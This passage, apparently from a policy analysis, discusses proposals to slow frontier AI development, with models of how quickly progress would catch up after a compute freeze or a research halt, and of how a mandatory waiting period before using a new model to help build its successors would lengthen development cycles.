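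Critics distrust the call to slow down because of who is making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A limit that froze every company's position would benefit the leader. That is a reason for someone else to set the limit, but it does not show that slowing down would fail.

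#### Would AI catch up once the limit ended?

A temporary limit may delay progress by less time than it lasts if money, chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for two years while the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently. Companies could then train with about 11 times as much compute as soon as the freeze ended. That would add about 15 points on the Epoch index almost at once, equal to 13 months of progress at the recent rate.

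Halting research as well would reduce the jump but not prevent a catch-up. Suppose research effort triples every year, λ is 0.5, and all AI research stops for one year. The result depends on whether companies keep adding staff and chips during the halt.

| Time since research resumed | Delay if staff and chips kept growing | Delay if their growth stopped too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months |
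| 1 year | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 3 months | 12 months |

People who expect a rapid catch-up are assuming the case in the middle column. Stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories would move the result closer to the last column, but at a much higher cost. Even a delay that fades gives safety researchers an extra year, provided the halt exempts their work. They would then face faster progress than before, just when they had to show that their new safeguards worked.

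Amodei's proposed "speed limit" would avoid a single moment of release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new leading model to help build later ones, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If building each model takes 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 16 percent. If AI shortened the building time to ten days, the same wait would more than double the cycle, and a 60-day wait would make it seven times as long.

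Such a wait has little effect while progress is slow but a large effect if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Adding researchers or chips cannot shorten the wait. But a company could keep using its older models in the meantime, so the slowdown would be smaller than in these figures. The wait would also not slow a rival that refused to observe it.
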